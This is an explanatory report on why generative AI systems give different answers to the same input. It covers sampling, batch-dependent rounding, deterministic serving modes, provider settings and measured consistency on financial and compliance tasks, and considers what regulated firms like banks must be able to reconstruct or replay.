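# Output inconsistency as a compliance and fairness problem for generative AI systems

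## Why the same input can give different answers, and what regulated firms must show

Output inconsistency occurs when a generative AI system gives different answers to the same input. Suppose two people with the same income, debts and payment history apply to the same lender for the same loan amount. The lender passes each file to a large language model, a program trained to produce text, and asks for a recommendation. The model recommends approving one applicant and refusing the other, though nothing in the files accounts for the difference. Engineers call the underlying property nondeterminism. It does little harm in a brainstorming tool, where users may even want it. It is a problem for banks, lenders, health services and medicine makers because their regulators and customers expect them to treat like cases alike and to explain individual decisions afterwards. How serious the problem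 is depends on where the variation comes from and what the firm has to show.

### How a model picks its words

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in all the text so far, including its own partial answer, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In sampling, the software picks at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three runs out of ten.

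Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the pick. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Take a step with only two candidates, "approve" with a score of 2.0 and "decline" with a score of 1.8. At T = 1 the gap between them is 0.2, and "approve" has a probability of 0.55, not much better than a coin toss. At T = 0.2 the division stretches the gap to 1.0 and the probability rises to 0.73. As T approaches 0 the gap grows without limit, and the software always picks "approve". (At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.) Temperature zero does nothing to the scores themselves, though. If something else pushes "decline" above "approve", the answer flips with no random draw involved.

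Small chances of picking a less probable token add up over a long answer. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 steps, a sampled run will pick it at every step only about 13 percent of the time. Because the model predicts each token from the ones before it, one different token near the start can change the rest of the answer.

A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, so two runs with the same seed should in principle make the same picks. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, it promised only a "best effort" at repeatable sampling. It also returned a code with each answer, called the system fingerprint, so that customers could notice changes to the system running the model. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match. Using the same seed repeats the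 random draws but does not guarantee that the probabilities will be the same the second time.

Advice to "set the temperature to zero" is also going out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave the setting out, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* notes that Google's servers ignore it. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud platform. Of the fourteen combinations, eight rejected temperature zero and four ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at that setting, and through one of its two routes it still changed its verdict on 4 of 70 prompts. A bank whose internal policy requires temperature zero may be unable to apply that policy to the model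 it has bought.

### Four sources of difference

Besides sampling, rounding can make a system's answers vary. Computers round their numbers, and the rounding can depend on which other customers' requests a server is handling at the same moment, which slightly shifts the model's scores for possible next words. Answers can also differ because the model, prompt, document store or a setting has changed. Finally, the wording or context can differ, including the applicant's phrasing, the earlier conversation, or the passages that a search tool has added to the request.

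| Source of difference | Does the model receive identical inputs? | What a fixed seed does |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes | Repeats the random draws |
| Numerical differences | Yes | Nothing |
| Version change | Sometimes: a new model may get the old request, but a new prompt or document store alters the request itself | Nothing |
| Wording or context | No | Nothing |

Two inputs are identical only if every character matches. OpenAI tells customers in *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* that one extra space, line break or hidden character can change the output. Only sampling and numerical differences are strictly nondeterminism, because in both cases the same system returns different output for the same characters.

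A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists providers putting a new model behind an old name among the causes of unstable output. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to one fixed set of weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), but the surrounding infrastructure, such as request routers, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and occasionally alters behaviour. Suzuki's results may include a similar case from another provider. On each of two consecutive days, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs of each prompt. But the verdict changed between the two days on one prompt through one route and on two prompts through the other, although the model identifier stayed the same. An outside customer cannot tell what caused the change, and a lender that had tested on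 only one day would have concluded that the model's verdicts were stable.

Engineers define an identical input more narrowly than applicants do. If one applicant writes "self-employed since 2019" and another writes "I have run my own business for seven years", they have stated the same fact, but the model has received different inputs. It can be deterministic and still treat them differently. A lender that wants to treat like cases alike therefore has to test reworded applications as well as repeated ones, because resending the same file won't reveal inconsistency caused by wording.

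### What a firm must be able to show

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that variation between answers is good or bad only relative to the purpose of the task. It gives the example of a patient who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions should not change from one answer to the next, but a range of treatment options is welcome. Most regulated decisions call for consistent answers, and three expectations apply to them.

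Consistent treatment of like cases means that the relevant facts should decide the outcome. This requirement concerns how people are treated, and it is easy to confuse with rules about how systems perform. For example, the American rules on electronic records that Suzuki quotes require "consistent intended performance" from the software. A system with steady approval and error rates could satisfy a reasonable reading of that phrase and still give two identical applicants opposite answers.

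Auditability means that someone other than the decision-maker can check a decision later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it, for AI agents, as keeping decisions and actions reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from accountability, the ability to determine whether someone complied and who was responsible. It argues that a firm has to build auditability into the system beforehand, because an investigator who arrives afterwards can work only with the evidence that exists.

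Commentators overstate the third expectation, that a firm can reproduce its decisions. *Reproducibility*, a 2026 article on the trade site TechTarget, warns that automation built on language models is "doomed" in critical operations because regulators' reproducibility requirements are unforgiving. Suzuki found no general requirement in the rules for medical devices and several neighbouring fields that a system return the same output character for character, except in a draft European rule for medicine makers. The rules repeatedly require that someone can check a recorded result. This finding is more credible because Suzuki, who built a document-checking system with exactly reproducible output at a Tokyo company, had some reason to prefer the opposite. Similarly, a proposal from Singapore's financial regulator says a firm should document its AI development so that an independent party can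 understand and "potentially replicate" the system and its results, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### Reconstruction and replay

That loose wording covers two abilities, reconstruction and replay, and a firm may have the first without the second. Reconstruction means showing from stored records what a system received, what it returned, and which version and settings it used. Replay means running the past case again with the same inputs and settings to see whether the result is the same. For the refused applicant, reconstruction would produce the loan file, the lender's instructions to the model, any policy documents the model consulted, the answer, and the name of the employee who approved it. Replay would send the file, instructions, and documents to the model again.

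Reconstruction mostly takes discipline, but firms and researchers often fall short. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on AI trading agents and checked whether each study recorded five things: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between an order and the intention behind it, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study recorded all five. Studies most often recorded the agent's reasoning, which is the weakest evidence because a model's explanation can misstate why it acted.

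Firms also need to organise the records they save. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) reports a test on 44 records of AI agents developing trading strategies. When the files were organised by stage and linked to one another, an AI auditor found all the required evidence, and all 44 replays succeeded. With the same files unorganised, it found 43 percent of the evidence, and no replay succeeded. The replays reran the validation and the historical trading tests but reused the judging model's saved proposal. The experiment therefore shows that good records can make the software around a model repeatable, but it did not test whether the model would make the same proposal again.

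Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether a hosted model, one that runs on a provider's shared servers, gives the same answer to the same input. They wanted to use the model as a judge that ranks candidate solutions, and decided in advance that its answers to identical requests sent a day apart had to agree at a level of 0.99. Over 100 pairs of requests, agreement was 0.78. In a follow-up, agreement was almost the same within a day (0.805) as across days (0.800), which suggests that overnight changes to the service were not the main cause. Every request had arrived, every answer had the right format, and the stored requests matched the originals exactly, so complete records did not show that the answers were repeatable. The same limit applies to a lender's records, although a yes-or-no lending decision might repeat more often than a full ranking, because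 any two candidates changing places lowers a ranking's agreement.

Ren and colleagues point out that an auditor who replays a request and gets a different answer cannot tell whether sampling, a changed model version or a changed input caused the difference. A record of the version, settings and exact input can at least rule out changes on the firm's side. Some developers no longer attempt more than such a record. The claim that the hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is reproducible rests on a trail of hashes, short codes computed from each request and response that change if anyone alters a character. The trail proves what the tool sent and received. By default, though, the tool stores only the hashes, and nobody can recover the text from them, so a lender that copied this design would also need to store the full text.

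Suzuki makes a good case for replay, even though the rules rarely require it. A stored answer shows what the system produced on the day, but it cannot show that the system the firm validated still produces that answer, or which past decisions would change under a new model. Where answers vary from run to run, one different result after an update does not prove that the update caused it, because it might have happened anyway. Replay also becomes impossible once a hosted model is retired, leaving only the stored record. AI companies retire these models on a few months' notice, while European rules require makers of medical devices to keep technical documentation for at least ten years.

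### Measuring disagreement

The disagreement rate is the share of pairs of runs on the same input that end in different decisions. If a model approves a given case with probability p, independently on each run, then the probability that the first run approves and the second declines is p(1−p). The reverse order has the same probability, so the disagreement rate is 2p(1−p). At p = 0.9, when the model approves the case nine times in ten, the rate is still 18 percent. It peaks at 50 percent when p = 0.5 and falls to about 2 percent at p = 0.99.

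In practice nobody knows p, so a tester runs the case several times and counts the pairs of runs that disagree. Five runs make ten pairs, and if four runs approve and one declines, four of the ten disagree. The tester has to calculate the disagreement rate for each case and then average the rates. If half the applicants in a portfolio are always approved and the other half have a 50 percent chance of approval on each run, the average disagreement rate is 25 percent. Putting the overall approval rate of 75 percent into the formula would give 37.5 percent, because this treats differences between applicants as differences between runs.

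Summary statistics can hide inconsistency between runs. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two runs of the same GPT-5.4 procedure, which decided which of 1,131 research records to keep for a literature review. The first run kept 493 and the second 509, with nearly the same accuracy, yet the two runs gave different decisions on 94 records, or 8.3 percent. If a firm screened applicants this way, a manager watching only the totals would see almost no change, even though some applicants would get a different decision depending on the run.

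What counts as a different answer also matters. Suzuki asked models whether public documents for blood glucose meters met particular items of official guidance. One item called for at least two meters in a study and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, citing precision studies that used ten meters; "Not satisfied" once, citing a different study in the same document with too few measurements; and "Cannot determine" three times. Seven of the ten possible pairs of runs therefore disagree on the decision itself.

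The same model, reached through the same route, varied its exact text on all 70 prompts, the passages it cited on 23, and its verdict on 11. Differences in wording alone are usually harmless. Differences in the cited passages are more concerning because a human reviewer relies on those passages to check the verdict, and two reviewers shown different evidence may reach different conclusions even when the model's label is the same. Agreement across a handful of runs is also weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. Suzuki calculates that five identical runs rule out, at the 95 percent level, only a chance of change above 45 percent per run.

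None of these measures shows whether the answers are right. If a case has one correct decision, a disagreement rate of 18 percent means that the model is wrong in either 10 percent or 90 percent of runs, and repetition alone cannot show which. In the literature review, 316 of the records belonged, according to human checks. Both runs kept 247 of these, they disagreed on 29, and both wrongly rejected the other 40.

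## One prompt run a thousand times at temperature zero

In September 2025, Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company in San Francisco, sent a language model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model was a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The temperature was set to zero, so the software made no random draws and the answers should have been identical. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

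All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, through "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The eight "New York City" answers can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so at least 72 came from later differences among the "Queens" answers.

The measured inconsistency depends on how much of the text is compared. The wording of the birthplace differs in 1.6 percent of pairs of runs. The complete texts differ in at least 92 percent of pairs, because no run matches more than 77 of the other 999.

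### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the size. In a format with three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1253.4, and the computer stores 1250. What gets lost depends on which numbers meet first, as an example from Thinking Machines Lab shows:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

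0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change such a large number, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. The laboratory also took eight numbers whose exact total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

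A language model computes its scores through many long sums, each feeding into the next. Changing the order of the additions shifts the scores slightly.

### Other people's requests

Thinking Machines Lab argues that timing differences in parallel hardware, the usual explanation for inconsistent answers at temperature zero, cause almost none of the inconsistency. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, has many cores working at once. In some GPU programs, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on tiny differences in timing. But when the lab multiplied the same two large grids of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. The calculation that produces a model's scores typically has no step where the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, so a server that receives exactly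 the same set of requests returns exactly the same answers.

Servers group requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because a GPU processes many requests together far more efficiently than one at a time. A customer controls only their own request in the batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. With a large batch, the software can give each row of numbers to one core, which adds it up from start to finish. With a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines their subtotals.

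In the three-digit format, the result of 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 depends on how the additions are grouped. A single core working from left to right gets 1004, stores it as 1000, and still has 1000 after two more additions. If two cores share the work, one gets 1000 from the first pair and the other gets 8 from the second, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. The exact total is 1012. Neither method is faulty, but a customer whose request is processed in a small batch gets a different number from one whose request is processed in a large batch.

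Real formats can be nearly as coarse as this one. Many models do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, which keeps fewer than three significant decimal digits, although the hardware usually keeps running totals at higher precision before rounding them. In bfloat16, the next number above 20 is 20.125, so a single rounding can make two tokens with scores near 20 tie or swap places.

At temperature zero, a small shift in token scores usually changes nothing, because one token scores far higher than the rest. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, as "Queens" and "New" presumably did, the shift can reverse their order, and the outputs differ from that point on. The split of 992 to 8 also reflects the mix of batches on the server during the test, so a busier or quieter server might have produced a different split.

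*The Token Not Taken* (2026) accepts this account and concludes that a seed and a deterministic server solve separate problems. Services that run on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same weakness as those that run on GPUs, according to Thinking Machines Lab.

### From different words to different decisions

Longer answers have more places where a near-tie can occur. Microsoft warns customers that raising the limit on an answer's length will generally make responses less deterministic, even with a seed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version all changed the answers of models at temperature zero, most of all in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A rounding difference early in the working can lead to a different line of argument and affect accuracy. Even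 if a lender asks such a model for only one word, "approve" or "decline", that word depends on the long working before it.

Most forks do not go that far. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* tested whether batching changes how models handle safety questions, such as whether they refuse a dangerous request. Automatic labels changed on 0.51 percent of the safety items and 0.14 percent of the ability items. Of the 63 apparent changes the researchers examined, only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which put the true rate for the whole test at 0.16 percent. If the same rate held for a lender with 50,000 applications a year, server traffic would change the outcome of about 80. The rate for credit files could be higher or lower, depending on how many are borderline. The next section covers direct measurements of how often models change their answers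 on financial tasks.

The same paper gives the best evidence that batching causes these changes. The researchers reran 55 cases in which the label had flipped. On standard serving software, 22 flipped again, but none did when the researchers switched on a mode that removes the effect of batch size.

### Making the sums independent of the batch

That mode implements batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the three operations in the model that add up long rows of numbers, so that each always adds in the same order.

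Normalisation rescales a row of numbers to keep their typical size steady, which requires adding up their squares. The fix is to process each row on a single core, even when the batch is small and other cores are idle. This wastes some capacity, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the model's computation, is harder to make consistent. Standard software chooses among several methods according to the batch size, and some of them use chip instructions that add numbers in a different order. The laboratory used one method for every batch size. Its version ran about 20 percent slower than Nvidia's library.

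Attention, the step in which the model uses earlier tokens to work out the next one, caused the most trouble because its sums run along the whole text. GPUs process a long text in pieces, and ordinary software sets the number of pieces to keep all the cores busy. It might cut 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, and into a different number when the server is busier. The laboratory fixed the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, a text of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the subtotals cover the same tokens every time. The server also has to join its stored results for earlier tokens and the results for new tokens into one continuous row before it starts adding. Otherwise the boundaries between pieces would depend on where the stored results end.

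With these repairs, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The repairs ensure that the model picks the same token each time, but they don't widen the gap between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. An applicant whose file makes two answers almost equally likely will get the same answer on every run, but a small change in wording could still reverse it.

The guarantee also holds only for a given combination of hardware and software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different type of GPU or version of PyTorch, the underlying programming library, may give a different result, though that result will also be the same on every run. To replay a decision five years later, a bank would have to keep the old hardware and software as well as the old model.

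### What deterministic serving costs

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much its deterministic software slows a model down, using a smaller Qwen model on one GPU. Producing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improvements to the attention step. An extra 16 seconds per thousand answers hardly matters to a lender making a few thousand short decisions a day, but it matters a great deal to a company that sells access to a model and keeps its GPUs as busy as it can.

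Other developers soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) appeared twelve days after the laboratory's findings. SGLang, like vLLM, is a free program for running models on one's own servers. In 50 trials, its ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while its deterministic mode produced only one in every test. The slowdown ranged from 24 to 55 percent, varying with the workload and the version of the attention code, and averaged 34 percent for the two faster versions. At that average, the same GPUs would serve about a quarter fewer requests. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, but SGLang's current manual, *Deterministic Inference*, also lists production use.

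Much of the demand for this work came from reinforcement learning rather than regulation. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model on scores given to its own answers, and training can go wrong if the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model on them round numbers differently. In one experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, a training run without a correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through, while one with identical arithmetic in both programs ran smoothly. Banks and lenders can also use this work, although its developers did not have them in mind.

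SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature zero. For each request, the software generates random-looking noise from the seed, adds it to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. The method picks tokens with the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but the same request and seed always give the same answer. A firm that runs its own servers can therefore get repeatable output without temperature zero, but it needs a rule for choosing seeds, because two identical applicants with different seeds could get different answers.

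vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, which an operator turns on with one setting. As of November 2026 its developers still call it a beta. They have tested it on a long list of models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and they warn of a possible loss of speed without giving a figure.

Turning on vLLM's batch-invariant mode does not guarantee batch invariance. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested the mode's first version on their machines and found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant. In 2026 a developer described another failure in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*. Two copies of vLLM, one using a shortcut that checks several tokens at once, should have given the same answer at temperature zero, but they sometimes gave different answers on Nvidia's L4 chips, which meet vLLM's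 stated hardware requirements. Any firm that relies on such a mode should run the Feynman experiment on its own machines, with its own prompts and a realistic load.

Sending requests one at a time does not avoid the problem either. Many servers use prefix caching, which stores intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. (An output cache stores finished answers instead.) A lender whose requests all start with the same instructions would trigger this reuse constantly. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, which ruled out any effect from other customers, and answers still changed when the server reused stored results. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which can change the order of the sums. The paper also points out that SGLang's published speed tests ran with this cache switched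 off, so they don't show how much determinism slows a server that normally relies on the cache.

The slowdown from making output repeatable may keep shrinking. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast standard code and pads each batch to a fixed size, so that the code always adds numbers in the same order. On three large models, it processed 15 to 324 percent more text in a given time than batch-invariant software. The gains are greatest on busy servers where every request has to be repeatable, which describes a bank's own system better than a public service with mixed customers.

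### What the providers promise

Firms that rent a model from its developer can't select any of these modes, and they are losing the older settings. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks both the seed and the system fingerprint as deprecated, meaning that OpenAI advises against relying on them, and repeats that "determinism is not guaranteed". OpenAI steers new projects to a newer interface called Responses, which has no seed setting, according to a customer's complaint on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still recommended the seed for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, so a compliance team that read only that guide could have built a control around a deprecated feature.

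Whether developers can use temperature zero now depends on the model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they must remove the temperature setting unless they turn reasoning off. They can do that on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A lender could use temperature zero on one of the first three models, but would lose the reasoning that might help with a difficult file.

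Anthropic's newest models are as strict. *Claude Fable 5*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, specifies a temperature of exactly 1.0 or none, so ordinary sampling is always on. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic adds that customers cannot switch off the model's reasoning, although the model determines when and how much to reason. AWS's *Request and Response* shows that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still accept a temperature. But Anthropic's *Glossary* states that even at zero "the results will not be fully deterministic", whether a customer uses Anthropic's own service or a cloud provider's.

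Some services discard the temperature setting instead of rejecting it. Google does this for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to its developer guide. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, does the same for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. This is worse for a regulated firm than an error message, because the firm's logs would record a temperature of zero for every request and an auditor might reasonably conclude that the model had run at that setting.

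### Pinning a version

A customer can try to keep the same model by pinning, which means requesting one fixed version by name so that the provider does not substitute a newer one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, snapshots, its term for fixed versions, let customers lock in a version so that behaviour stays consistent. Many of OpenAI's older models have snapshots with dates in their names, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but for GPT-6 Astra the page lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra.

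A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version, because the company changed its naming system between the two. A firm that wants to pin a model has to check whether the provider treats that name as fixed and record the answer.

Pinning a model version fixes only its weights. Anthropic tells customers that when a stable Claude model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an update to the software around it. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved test scores by up to 16.6 points.

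Pinned versions also expire, after which earlier runs can no longer be replayed. According to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the model launched on April 16, 2026, and AWS promises availability only until April 16, 2027.

### What the customer controls and what the operator controls

| Cause of a different answer | A firm that rents the model | A firm that runs the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Can set a temperature or seed on some models, mostly older ones | Can fix both for every request |
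| Rounding that varies with the batch or with prefix caching | Can only measure the effect | Can switch on a deterministic mode and test it |
| New chips or serving software | Can look for changes in repeated tests | Can keep the old setup or schedule the change |
| New model weights | Can pin a version until the provider retires it | Can keep a copy of the weights |
| Changed prompt, documents or settings | Full control | Full control |

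The limits in the middle column come from how providers choose to run their services, and a provider could sell deterministic serving if enough customers paid for the lost capacity. Until one does, a bank should not promise in a contract or internal policy that a rented model will return the same answer twice. The bank can reasonably promise a pinned version, a complete record of each request and response, and notice of any change the bank itself makes.

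Firms that run their own servers can replay decisions exactly, and at most lenders' volumes the loss of speed is a minor expense. The limit on which models they can use is a bigger drawback. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so a lender that insists on exact replay has to use a different model.

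## Financial and compliance tasks repeated on identical inputs

A bank that needs to reproduce a model's outputs exactly has to run the model on its own servers. Small models are the cheapest to run and may also be the most consistent. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) had five language models repeat three banking tasks and concluded that only the two smallest were fit for all regulated work. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes one of those two models.

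### Five models and three banking tasks

In the first task, a model answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, using passages retrieved by a search tool. In the second, it wrote a short client message with fixed fields and a legal disclaimer that had to match a template exactly. In the third, it turned a request such as "Compute total amount across all transactions" into a query for an invented database.

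Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. Khatchadourian and Franco kept the retrieved passages in a fixed order so that the search tool would not add variation. They counted two answers as the same only if every character matched.

| Model | Billions of weights | Document questions, temperature 0 | Document questions, temperature 0.2 | Client messages, temperature 0 | Database queries, temperature 0 |
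|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 8 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | "40B+", according to the paper | 56% | 25% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Answers to document questions varied most. Four of the five models wrote the same database query every time, even at temperature 0.2. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, scored 12.5 percent (2 of 16 runs) on every task at temperature zero.

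Sixteen runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-OSS-120B is 3.5 to 36 percent. For the small models, 16 matches out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 81 percent, so almost one run in five could still differ. Qwen's score on document questions at temperature 0.2 was 56 percent when the computer handled one request at a time, 94 percent with four at once and 56 percent again with sixteen. There is no obvious reason why four simultaneous requests should make a model more consistent, so much of that jump is probably chance.

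### Was size the cause?

Khatchadourian and Franco call models of 7 to 8 billion weights suitable for "all regulated tasks" and GPT-OSS-120B "non-compliant". They suggest that inconsistency at that scale is "an emergent property of model architecture". The Feynman experiment contradicts this, because changing only the serving software made a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B fully consistent. Size may still matter indirectly, because operators usually spread a large model over several GPUs, and the number of GPUs can affect rounding.

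The table supports a size effect less strongly than the paper claims. GPT-OSS-120B clearly differs from the two small models, but it is only one model. Llama, with 70 billion weights, was more consistent than Mistral Medium, which the paper places in the same size range or a smaller one. If Llama and the small models were equally consistent, a gap as large as 12 matches against 16 would still occur by chance about one time in ten, by the paper's own statistical test.

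The serving software, rather than model size, could explain the differences in consistency. Qwen ran on a local computer, and the other four models ran on watsonx, IBM's cloud service. Granite was also consistent on watsonx, so the cloud alone cannot explain the spread. But a follow-up, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), grouped models by consistency, and the same Granite model was in the top group when it ran locally and in a group with 50 to 90 percent consistency when it ran on watsonx. In the same data, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 88.5 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 9.7 percent. Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of these two models, but both are probably much larger than 8 billion weights, so a simple size effect would have put them near the bottom.

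Reasoning is the other likely explanation. GPT-OSS-120B is the only reasoning model of the five, and its long reasoning leaves more room for near-ties. If the test compared the reasoning as well as the answer, which the paper does not state, almost any small change would have counted as a failure. The model's odd results fit this explanation. It did as badly on simple database queries, where every other model was perfect, as on open questions. Raising the temperature did not make it worse on any task, and on queries its score rose to 31 percent. Running the same model with less reasoning, or on a deterministic server, would help to separate these explanations, but the study did neither.

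Exact text match is also a poor guide to whether a decision changed. Two database queries that differ only in a column's label return the same total. Khatchadourian and Franco therefore also counted the runs that cited different sources or gave different figures. For Qwen's document answers at temperature 0.2, up to 37.5 percent of runs did so, which means the randomness altered facts. They don't report this count for GPT-OSS-120B, so its 14 mismatches in 16 could be anything from rewording to wrong totals.

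In September 2026 Khatchadourian published a correction to the follow-up, removing its advice on which model sizes to use for regulated work because model size, provider, prompts and number of repeats had all varied together, so the data could not show which of them mattered. The small models' good results still stand as observations, and a bank may well choose a small model. The bank would benefit mainly from controlling the machine that runs the model, which it could also do with a larger model whose weights can be downloaded.

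### Same decision, different steps

The follow-up covers agents, programs in which a model works in steps and calls tools, such as a sanctions check or a customer database, before it decides. Khatchadourian runs the agent several times on each case and records every tool call. One score is the share of runs that reach the same decision as the first run. Another is the share that make the same sequence of tool calls, with the same inputs, as the first run.

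A third score measures whether the decision rests on the evidence, by calculating the share of claims in the agent's stated reasons that match something the tools returned. For a match, names and figures must agree, and the number of words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both, must be at least 0.6. "Customer rated high risk" and "customer risk rating high" share three of five distinct words, so they just pass. When people checked 100 examples, they agreed with the method on 89 percent. But the method ignores word order, so the claim "Smith paid Jones" would match a record that Jones paid Smith, which is a serious mistake in a money-laundering check.

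The original abstract of *Replayable Financial Agents*, on the ICLR 2026 website, reported a correlation of 0.45 between consistency and evidence support, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It covered 74 combinations of model and task, from 12 models with 8 to 24 runs each. If that correlation were right, a bank could use repetition as a simple test of whether an agent's answers are supported by its evidence.

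The correction invalidates this finding entirely. The 74 combinations were tested without tools, so they were not agents, and the figure of 0.45 relied on reconstructed data. A second version of the paper used agents in 4,705 runs and reported a correlation of −0.11. But the "faithfulness" field recorded only whether a decision matched the label that the test's author had given the case, and nobody measured evidence support in the agent runs. The −0.11 is also weak evidence of how consistency relates to choosing the correct label, because some labels were faulty and the uncertainty interval, from −0.49 to 0.31, allows a moderate correlation in either direction.

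Khatchadourian also withdrew the claim that the largest models need 3.7 times as many test cases as small ones. The formula behind it cannot produce a number above 3.5.

The later *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives better evidence about the steps themselves. In July 2026, it ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the same 100 invented cases. Half were alerts about suspicious transactions, which the agent could dismiss, investigate or escalate, and half were errors in financial data. After excluding ten cases with unusable records, the benchmark measured how often runs matched the most common result for their case.

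| What the comparison covers | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95% | 94% |
| Names and order of the tools | 69% | 67% |
| Names, order, inputs and results | 52% | 45% |

The figures in the top row make the models look more consistent than they are, because a case that splits two to one across three runs still scores 67 percent. If every split was two to one, about 15 percent of Terra's cases and 17 percent of Sonnet's received more than one decision, and the disagreement rates were about 10 and 12 percent. At those rates, a bank handling thousands of alerts would have many cases in which the outcome depends on the run.

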